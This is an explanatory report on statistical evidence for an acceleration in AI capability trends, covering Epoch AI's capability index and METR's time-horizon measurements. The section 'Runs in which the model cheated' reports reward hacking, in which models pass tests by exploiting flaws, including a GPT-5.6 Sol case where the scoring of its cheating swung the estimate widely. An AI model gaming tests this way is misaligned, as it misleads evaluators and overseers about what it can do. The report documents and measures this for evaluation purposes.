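The public index covers only models released since 2023. For this analysis, Epoch AI went back to December 2021 and accepted older models with as few as three benchmark results, although every model at the frontier had at least four. It then took these steps:

1. It refitted the ECI for all 149 models. The older models hardly changed the ranking of the rest.
2. It kept only models that beat every earlier score. This left 17 record-setters, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.
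3. It listed 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentile of the dates, nearly four per day.
4. At each candidate date, it fitted a hinge by least squares.
5. It chose the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as steep, and the hinge model explained 96.5% of the variation in the scores.

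Epoch AI first fitted the two lines separately and then shifted the second one until they met. A reader pointed out that this doesn't give the best-fitting pair of connected lines. Epoch AI switched to fitting both lines together and published an erratum. The slopes changed by about 0.1 points a year, and the break date moved from 9 April to 8 April.

A refit of the 17 published scores gives the same slopes, and the fit depends little on the exact day of the break. The sum of squared residuals is only 2% larger if the lines meet on 29 February 2024, and 1% larger if they meet on 13 May.

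### The evidence against a single line

Epoch AI compared the hinge with a single line using AIC and BIC. The table adds a quadratic, a smooth curve that Epoch AI didn't try in this analysis. The quadratic's scores and all the sums of squared residuals are calculations from the published data, not Epoch AI's results.

| Curve | Parameters | Sum of squared residuals | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
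| One line | 2 | 236.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 179.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Hinge, date chosen by search | 4 | 138.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converted the gap in AIC between the line and the hinge into an evidence ratio of 13.5, and the gap in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7. If a break and no break were equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 5.7 implies an 85% chance of a break. Both conversions treat the break date as an ordinary parameter even though Epoch AI searched for it, so they overstate the evidence for a break.

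An F-test can take the search for the date into account. Epoch AI didn't run one, but its two AIC values are enough for a rough version, again as a calculation from its figures:

1. Removing AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter leaves 48.8 − 4 = 44.8 for the line and 43.6 − 8 = 35.6 for the hinge.
2. The difference, 9.2, equals 17 · ln(RSS₁/RSS₂), so the ratio of the two sums of squared residuals is e^(9.2/17) ≈ 1.72.
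3. At a given date, the hinge has one more coefficient than the line and leaves 17 − 3 = 14 degrees of freedom. The statistic is F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 ≈ 10.

If the break date had been fixed in advance, the 5% threshold would be 4.6 and the p-value about 0.007. For a searched date, Andrews's table gives a threshold of 9.11 for one coefficient with 10% trimmed from each end, which the result barely exceeds. That table is only approximate for a short series with a trend. A Davies-style upper bound, computed for these 17 release dates with the search limited to their 10th to 90th percentile, puts the p-value at no more than about 0.04. Accounting for the search therefore weakens the evidence from strong to modest.

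Even 0.04 is probably too low. The calculation assumes independent errors of equal size, but record-setting scores depend on one another, and the first five records account for 78% of the squared residuals from the hinge fit.

The quadratic falls between the line and the hinge on both AIC and BIC. The hinge beats it by 2.5 points on AIC and 1.6 on BIC, a small margin for 17 models. Epoch AI listed the lack of a comparison with smooth growth as a limitation of its analysis. In its summary of the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI also noted that real accelerations might be more continuous than a model with a single breakpoint allows.

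### What the resamples show

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, with replacement. The hinge had a lower AIC than the single line in 90% of the resamples and a lower BIC in about 80%. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the break was fairly robust.

The 90% measures how much the preference for a hinge depends on individual models. It doesn't test the hypothesis of no break, because it doesn't show how often a steady trend would produce the same preference. Every resample comes from the same 17 points, which already bend upwards, so most resamples would still contain the bend even if it were an accident of which models came out when and how they happened to score.

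Repeated points add to the problem, because a resample of 17 contains about 11 different models on average, but AIC and BIC are calculated as if all 17 were separate evidence.

A proper test would simulate series without a break and count how often the hinge beats a trend with no break by as much as it did in the real data. The bound of 0.04 estimates that share. By the same method, with 17 models and no break, the hinge would have the lower AIC in up to a third of the series and the lower BIC in up to a sixth.

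Epoch AI got its intervals from a different and better bootstrap, which resampled the dataset and identified the records again each time. The 90% intervals were:

| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Slope after the break | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

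The two slope intervals don't overlap, which supports a real difference in pace. But the best-fitting break date is re-estimated in each resample, and this rarely produces a speed-up close to 1, so the interval for the speed-up excludes "no change" more easily than it should.

The interval for the break date spans 17 months and ends 24 days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI says the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, but its interval, taken literally, puts the break before any of them came out.

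### The first models in the series

The earliest scores are also the least certain. Gopher scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. Megatron-Turing NLG, the Microsoft and Nvidia model that set the third record, scores 110, with an interval from 94 to 127. That interval is 33 points wide, equal to about two years of progress at the newer pace.

Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. The table shows a check of this using the published scores, with the break kept at 8 April 2024 and the only change being which record the series starts from. Epoch AI would refit the index, whereas this check leaves the scores as they are.

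| First record counted | Models | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 (Epoch AI's choice) | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times | 61 |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 14 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 times | 1.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 times | 36 |

The slope after the break is between 15.5 and 16.2 points a year in every row. The speed-up ranges from 1.5 to 6.1 times because the earlier slope depends heavily on where the series starts. Dropping the first three models makes the evidence for a break much stronger, so Epoch AI's choice to extend the data backwards did not create the result and, if anything, weakened the evidence for it.

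The LLaMA-65B row shows how a record rule can go wrong at the start of a series. Meta released that model 18 days before GPT-4. It scored 109, which wasn't a record because GPT-3.5 had scored 119 a year earlier. But if the data begin in January 2023, LLaMA-65B has no earlier model to beat and becomes the first record. The large jump from LLaMA-65B to GPT-4 then makes progress before April 2024 look fast, and F falls to 1.6, far below the ordinary threshold of 4.8.

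This may have affected an earlier fit. Ho and colleagues, whose framework underlies the ECI, looked for an acceleration in data from 2023 onwards and also found a breakpoint in April 2024, although their chart caption gives March. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 of their capability units a year. This was just short of the doubling they required to count an acceleration as detected. That rule also gave frequent false alarms in their simulations.

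On their scale, the two models that anchor the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 0.84 units apart, which equals 20 ECI points. The slopes therefore convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, close to the later result. However, the frontier rose only 0.07 units between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, so the slope of 0.352 units a year over that stretch probably reflects a weak model at the start of the data, as in the LLaMA-65B row. When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, they found a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

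The two analyses are not independent confirmations. They use the same method, mostly the same benchmark results and largely the same models.

### A bend in April or a jump in September

A hinge can make a jump look like a change in slope, so the bend in April may be a jump at a later date. The first reasoning models are an obvious candidate. The record was 132.3 in May 2024, o1-mini raised it to 136.4 in September, and o1 reached 142.3 in December.

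Fitting separate lines to the nine records before 12 September 2024 and the eight from that day on tests this possibility. The first line rises by 8.3 points a year and the second by 13.5, with a jump of 4.7 points between them. Their sum of squared residuals is 133.0, slightly lower than the hinge's 138.2. The two lines have four coefficients in total, the same number of parameters as the hinge if its date is counted as a parameter.

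The data therefore fit a bend in April about as well as a jump in September followed by somewhat faster growth. Neither date was fixed before the data came in. The choice matters for forecasts because, if the September jump is right, part of the gain would be a one-time step and the lasting speed-up would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.85.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI returned to the question with more curves and more data in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. The study used four metrics:

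- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with one result for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI prepared each metric in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record at release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between them. This interpolation prevents a period with more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

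It then fitted eight curves to each version. Two of them divide the data:

- The reasoning split has one line for reasoning models and another for all other models, so it allows both a jump and a change in slope.
- The piecewise fit uses BIC to choose between a single line and a line with one break.

The other six were a single straight line and five curves that speed up smoothly: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Time horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential fit to them means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

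To compare the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cut-off date and measured the error of the curve's predictions for later models. It then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off, a horizon that Epoch AI chose in advance. This resembles real forecasting because each curve is scored only on models released after the cut-off.

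Progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics had accelerated relative to a single line fitted to the data since 2023. The reasoning split, which fits separate trends to reasoning models and other models, performed best on all three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several smooth curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

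A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent training on the test's unusual setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. Mathematics and programming, by contrast, are natural targets for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check.

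The results held across the four versions of the data. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve fit best. It described this check as an approximate technique, not a formal test. Together these checks are a small multiverse analysis, which reduces the risk that one convenient choice produced the result.

The backtest can't remove the effect of hindsight. The first cut-off for the ECI was June 2024, so all the models used to check the predictions came out after the April 2024 break that Epoch AI had already found. The first cut-off was September 2024 for mathematics and January for time horizons. A curve that speeds up was bound to have an advantage over a straight line in that period. Epoch AI also chose its eight curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have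 drawn the second line of the reasoning split, because no reasoning model was on the market.

The cross-validation is good evidence that a single trend line would have forecast badly after mid-2024, but it is not an independent discovery of the break.

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models also obscures a change within the non-reasoning group. According to a later set of scores from Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models since September 2024. But the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last large non-reasoning model in the series. Reasoning models can't explain that increase. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other developers needed a year to catch up, in which case the slow period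 before April 2024 is partly the result of one unusually strong model.

### Records set after the analysis

Models released after Epoch AI published its hinge provide a better test because they could not have influenced it. Four models set new records between February and June 2026. The table compares their scores with forecasts calculated from the December 2025 data, using the three curves fitted to the original 17 records.

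| Model | Released | Score | One line | Hinge | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.8 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 |

The single line's forecasts are all 3 to 6 points too low, while those of the hinge and the quadratic are never off by more than 1.5 points. For Claude Fable 5, the single line's forecast is below the score's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

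Epoch AI has refitted the index since December, so scores from before and after the refit are not exactly comparable, but both versions use the same two anchor models. The refit changed Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, by less than one point.

These four models make it hard to defend one steady slope from 2021 to 2026, and they confirm the recent pace of about 15 points a year. They can't show when the pace changed, or whether it changed suddenly, because the quadratic, which has no break, predicts them as well as the hinge does. The two forecasts will separate slowly, and by mid-2026 they were still only half a point apart.

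### Stretching the axis

All of these fits assume that a point on the ECI means the same amount of progress at 110 as at 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A benchmark can rank models, but it can't measure the gaps between them on a scale with equal steps. A claim about acceleration needs such a scale because it compares the size of gains at different levels.

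The break depends on how the index is scaled. The hinge's two lines meet at a score of about 129.4. If a new index left scores below 129.4 unchanged and counted each point above that level as 0.54 points, every model would keep its rank, but the two lines would become one straight line rising 8.3 points a year. A different rescaling could move the break to 2023 or turn the speed-up into a slowdown. Trends in time horizons depend on the choice of axis in the same way.

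Epoch AI's scale is not arbitrary, because each point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. On ARC-AGI, the fitted slope implies that the frontier's odds were growing about 5.5-fold a year before the break and about 24-fold a year after it. This is a claim about test results, so it can be checked against the data whatever scale someone prefers for capability in general.

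The index assumes that a logistic curve is right for every benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. Lewis considers the choice of curve relatively minor because changing it would leave the overall picture much the same. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models.

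He worries more about the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape. The index has to link old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones. It converts a gain on each benchmark into a gain in capability by dividing the change in log odds by the benchmark's slope. If the true curves of old and new benchmarks differ in shape, the conversion is wrong by different amounts on either side of the link, and steady progress can appear to bend there.

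Lewis found signs that the mix of benchmarks in the index had changed around the time of the break. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, and about twice as steep when he turned off the setting in Epoch AI's method that pulls estimates towards zero. Some of the acceleration might therefore come from increasingly testing models on what they had become good at.

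METR's time horizon might have a similar weakness, because its task set combines very short software tasks with longer ones that may separate strong and weak models more sharply. Epoch AI described a 40% acceleration in time horizons from October 2024 as consistent with its own result. If both trends break where an old set of tests is replaced by a new one, their agreement could be a shared artefact rather than independent support.

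WeirdML also fits this explanation. It is a single benchmark with a relatively shallow slope, so it has no such join, and it showed no acceleration. But the same result fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers hadn't trained models for that setting.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could also have steeper slopes because they separate models better, in which case the index would be working properly. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most tested models are recent and score near the ceiling on them, which leaves little information about the shape of the curve. Lewis also had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself.

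A more direct check would refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks and see whether the bend appears in each. Lewis did not try this because, with so few benchmarks per model, he expected the split data to be too sparse to reveal even a real change in trend.

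## Start dates and measurement choices in METR's time-horizon trend

Growth in METR's time horizons also seemed to speed up in 2024, but the size of the speedup depends on where the trend line starts. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it published doubling times of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. These equal growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

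### Three start dates

The table compares METR's figures, in days, for its old and new task sets, with 95% intervals where METR gave them. The refit is a calculation from published data, not a METR result. It uses the old-task horizons that Epoch AI republished, and the record-setting models and release dates listed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), with Claude Opus 4.5 added.

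| Start | METR, old tasks | METR, new tasks | Refit, old tasks | Records in the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 197 | 16 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 166 | 13 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 131 | 11 |

The series starts in 2019 because GPT-2, its oldest model, was released that year. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks because those models would have needed a different tool-using set-up. The 196.5-day doubling time therefore combines their old scores with new scores for later models. The 2023 start comes from the new measurements, which begin that year. METR gives no reason for starting in 2024.

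METR also doesn't say how many models each window contains. It counts 11 state-of-the-art models on the new tasks, or 14 including the three old models. One or two of the 11 are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the 88.6-day estimate is based on nine or ten models.

METR calculates its intervals for the doubling time by resampling tasks and runs, not models, so they show how much the doubling time might change with a different set of tasks, but not whether it depends on a few unusual models. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days with the old tasks but not with the new ones, so the evidence for a speed-up depends partly on which tasks METR used.

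The refit matches METR's old-task figures for 2019 and 2023 to within about a day, but gives 131 days instead of 108.9 for 2024. The reason is unclear, though METR may have used a different list of models. Some readers have misread the windows. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post that put the new pace at about tenfold a year, took the three-month doubling to cover only 2025 and the four-month doubling to cover 2024 and 2025, but METR's table labels them as starting in 2024 and 2023, respectively.

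### The claim of a faster trend from 2024

Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the trend might have sped up, but the faster pace rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The refit list has six records from that period, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A line through them gives a doubling time of 121 days, with a 95% interval of 88 to 191 days. The long-run doubling time was then about 212 days, just outside the interval. This is weak evidence of a speedup because people picked out this stretch after seeing that it looked steep.

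Models released later give a fairer test. The table compares two forecasts that use only records up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one from a line fitted to all 11 records and one from a line fitted to the last six. All values are in minutes, are based on the old tasks, and are again calculated from the published data.

| Model | Measured horizon | Forecast from all records since 2019 | Forecast from records since 2024 |
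|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 91 | 48 | 80 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 110 | 63 | 129 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 137 | 69 | 153 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 162 | 97 | 277 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 | 98 | 285 |

The long-run line underestimates the time horizons of all five models by factors of 1.7 to 2.9. The faster line is within 20% for four of them and too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The pace therefore didn't return to the old trend in 2025, though these results can't show when it changed.

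### Searching for the date of the break

Epoch AI reported that progress on METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024. An independent blogger put the change in spring 2024, after finding that two joined lines had a better BIC than one. A reader told the blogger that hinge dates had proved unreliable in their past work, so the blogger refitted the lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the AI models. The median breakpoint was 2024.3, and the 5th to 95th percentile range was 2023.0 to 2024.4.

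That range probably understates the uncertainty, because subsets that share 80% of their points resemble one another. Even a simple average would vary only about half as much across them as across independent samples.

The two analyses disagree mostly because they use different release dates. Epoch AI's table dates each model by the version that METR tested, which puts GPT-4o in November 2024 and GPT-3.5 in September 2023. METR dates them by their original release, in May 2024 and March 2022. Under Epoch AI's dates, neither model sets a record, so both drop out of the trend.

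The results below are again calculated from the published horizons by fitting a hinge to each version of the data. The last row uses METR's dates and keeps the break in May 2024, but starts the series in 2023.

| Data | Records | Break | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's dates | 16 | May 2024 | 225 days | 134 days | 19 |
| Epoch AI's dates | 14 | October 2024 | 200 days | 138 days | 10 |
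| METR's dates, from 2023 | 13 | May 2024 | 355 days | 131 days | 24 |

With Epoch AI's dates, the refit almost exactly reproduces Epoch AI's result, a break in early October followed by 44% faster growth. With METR's dates, the break comes five months earlier and the speed-up rises to 68%. Two models' release dates therefore account for most of the disagreement. As with the ECI, growth after the break is similar in every row, while growth before it depends on where the series starts.

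The break clears Andrews's threshold of 9.11 for a searched date easily with METR's dates and barely with Epoch AI's.

Readers of the blogger's analysis also objected that two lines always fit better than one. The blogger replied that BIC penalises the extra parameters. A critic considered BIC arbitrary and proposed updating prior odds with the data, starting from, for example, 4 to 1 in favour of a single line. Converting the BIC differences into Bayes factors, as Epoch AI did for the ECI, gives about 88 in favour of a break with METR's dates and 7 with Epoch AI's. With the critic's example prior, the odds in favour of a break are then 22 to 1 with METR's dates but only 1.7 to 1 with Epoch AI's. Both figures overstate the case for a break, as the Bayes factor for the ECI did.

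Gradual acceleration could also explain the bend. With METR's dates, a quadratic curve fits the horizons almost as well as the hinge does, and its BIC is about one point lower. The data thus support faster growth but don't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

Another reader suggested fitting separate lines to models that reason at length and those that don't. The blogger did so and thought the result was good evidence that reasoning had caused the change. Epoch AI's later four-metric study also favoured this split. But with METR's dates, as with the ECI, the best-fitting break came months before the first reasoning model.

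### New tasks and new models

Switching from the old tasks to the new ones shortened the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% more rapid, but 20% is the reduction in doubling time, which corresponds to a 26% higher growth rate.

The new tasks lowered the scores of early models and raised those of later ones. The scores of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old tasks and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on the new ones. The change in tasks alone shortens the doubling time between these two models from 172 days to 151.

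METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rules for selecting them. It considers them better overall and accepts that the trend now measures something slightly different. Moving to new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. On the new tasks, the change made little difference for the three models that METR ran on both the old and new software.

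METR also added five models to its list in February 2026. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov reports that by 20 February METR's estimate of the doubling time was 182.7 days overall and 122.6 days for the period since 2023. With the new models, akimakimov's own estimate for the period since 2024 lengthened from 89 to 100 days, while a fit to the last six months alone gave 45.5 days.

Few tasks determined the measured time horizons of 2025 models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of that year's progress fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Their topics were public, so a developer could have trained on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One of the researchers behind the original METR paper explained, in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that the team had made about the fewest tasks that would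 give acceptable error bars, because measuring time horizons takes a lot of data.

### From test runs to a time horizon

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a research note by Alexander Barry on how much the time horizons depend on the statistical method. METR had just corrected a mistake in its logistic fits, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat.

A strong model solves most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near the longest ones, and flattening the curve moves that point up. A weak model's 50% point lies near the shortest tasks, and flattening the curve moves it down. The mistake therefore made the trend too steep.

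Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Barry didn't refit the trend, but if the correction grew steadily from zero at the start of each window to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time since 2023 would lengthen from 131 to about 137 days, and the doubling time since 2024 from 89 to about 93 days. These changes are too small for the mistake to explain the speed-up.

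A logistic curve also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails one, the fit flattens the whole curve. Barry tested this by counting every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Other choices changed the newest horizons by more than the correction did:

- **Curve shape:** Reasonable alternatives to METR's logistic curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted held-out tasks best.
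- **Public tasks:** Using only tasks that METR had kept private cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- **Human times:** By Barry's estimate, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks are therefore probably overestimates. A rough correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but hardly affected models before Claude Opus 4.5.

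Barry found that reasonable choices generally gave estimates within METR's very wide confidence intervals, and considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But most of these changes lower only the newest points, which matters for a trend test. The difference between 12 and 7 hours is about three months of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2023. An analyst could therefore make the end of the trend look like a continued speed-up or a return to a slower pace without changing the start date.

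The required success rate is another choice. METR also publishes the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In the comments under *METR Time Horizons*, one reader saw almost no progress on this measure after GPT-4, a rapid rise up to o3 and then a return to the earlier pace. Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the choice of curve, since Barry's alternative curves raised recent 80% horizons by up to 100% while lowering the 50% ones.

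### Runs in which the model cheated

Some models pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs and decide whether to change the scores.

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023. METR had warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, and the two higher figures are well above that limit. The recent pace shown by a trend line ending at this model would depend heavily on which estimate it used.

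### The October 2026 re-analysis

Nguyen and Fithian recomputed the time horizons of 26 models from METR's public data. They started from a logistic curve with one slope for all models, the version that had done best in Barry's comparison, and built two alternatives.

Their Model 1 drops the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It replaces log₂ t in METR's original formula with a function of it:

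log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α measures a model's ability. The function f is the same for every model and can bend but never fall, with its shape estimated from the data. The fit showed that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

Model 2 also lets each task's difficulty differ from the value that f predicts, and lets related tasks share part of that deviation. It allows for dependence between repeated runs. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Several runs of the same task therefore provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

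Nguyen and Fithian tested two new models and the single-slope curve on groups of tasks left out of the fit, using four ways of scoring the predictions and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models beat the single-slope curve on all 12 combinations. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, all three methods gave nearly the same curves.

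Nguyen and Fithian explicitly don't challenge the exponential growth. They didn't calculate a new doubling time, and their models don't use release dates. Their changes to the horizons are concentrated in the GPT-4 era, just before the supposed break, so they probably affect the estimated speed-up more than the long-run trend. Refitting the trend to their horizons would show the size of both effects.

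Another of their results suggests that the bend in METR's chart doesn't come only from the flat stretch. They rescaled Model 2's estimates of each model's ability, α, to match METR's scale. The rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than Model 2's own horizons were. METR's chart seems to track ability well, even where its conversion into human time is doubtful, so a bend in the chart would also appear in the ability scores.

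### Fitting an S-curve instead

Ge and colleagues argue in their February 2026 paper that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve at least as well as an exponential one. Growth on an S-curve speeds up until the inflection point, at half the curve's maximum, and then slows as the curve levels off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and put the inflection at 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend.

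The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, while METR's line was fitted to logarithms. A 30% error is 3 minutes for a 10-minute horizon and 45 minutes for a 150-minute one, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, contribute most of the total error. Refitting the exponential to the same 15 models gives almost the same error as the paper reports, and four models from 2025, all above the line, account for 96% of it. The exponential fit poorly because recent growth had been faster than the long-run average, so its larger error is hardly evidence of a slowdown.

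The S-curve's forecast also failed almost immediately. A refit puts the curve's maximum at about 205 minutes, but METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's data stop at a model released five days before Claude Opus 4.5. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone doesn't rule out the curve. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the new tasks, and even the lower estimates of about 7 hours are twice the curve's maximum.

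Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which base ability follows one S-curve and is multiplied by a reasoning factor that follows another. The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off unless a new breakthrough arrives.

To explain why progress might look exponential before it levels off, they prove a result about several S-curves multiplied together. But an S-curve's percentage growth always falls over time, so the product's percentage growth must fall too. On a logarithmic chart, the product can only bend downwards, whereas METR's trend bent upwards in 2024. The two-part model they actually fitted avoids this problem because it adds reasoning as a new multiplier on top of base ability.

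Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that the different fitting methods make the errors hard to compare. They consider both the S-curve and continued exponential growth plausible, and they do not present the S-curve as a firm forecast.

In its FAQ, METR says S-curves are a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its maximum. For example, Ge and colleagues put this series' inflection point in the past and report that Kwa and colleagues had put it far in the future.

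### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, so the November update by Kinniment and colleagues used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. These results are strong evidence against the levelling-off that Ge and colleagues' two-part model predicted from mid-2026.

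The 110-day doubling time lies between METR's January estimates for trends starting in 2023 and 2024, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so its difference from either estimate doesn't measure acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned that difficulty might rise at a different rate for longer tasks, which could bend the chart as the flat stretch could.

The new tasks also include some that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend is weak evidence about real work. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These data cover a different kind of task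 and a higher success rate, so they don't show that METR's own trend slowed.

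## Detecting an acceleration in the most recent data

Claims that AI progress is speeding up usually concern the last few months, when a break is hardest to detect because few models have come out since the supposed change. One unusually strong model can be mistaken for a change in slope. The problem became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and METR then examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

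### Few models after the break

Searches for a break date exclude the ends of a series. Jaffe and Sherburn's search, for example, could not place a break at either of the last two releases.

An analyst can instead set the break near the end of the data and fit a line to the few models after it. Suppose the best score on an index like the ECI rises 15 points a year, a new frontier model comes out every two months, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. By luck, the latest model lands 4 points above the line. If the break is at the previous release, the slope since then is 39 points a year, 2.6 times the old one. If the break is eight months back and the three models in between lie on the old line, the best-fitting slope is only 1.2 times the old one.

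If the chart shows only record-setting models, the lucky point also remains the most recent one for more than three months, because the trend takes that long to catch up with a model 4 points ahead.

Now suppose the true pace doubles. For the same setting, the table shows the standard error of the slope ratio (the new slope divided by the old one), assuming the analyst knows the old line and the break date exactly.

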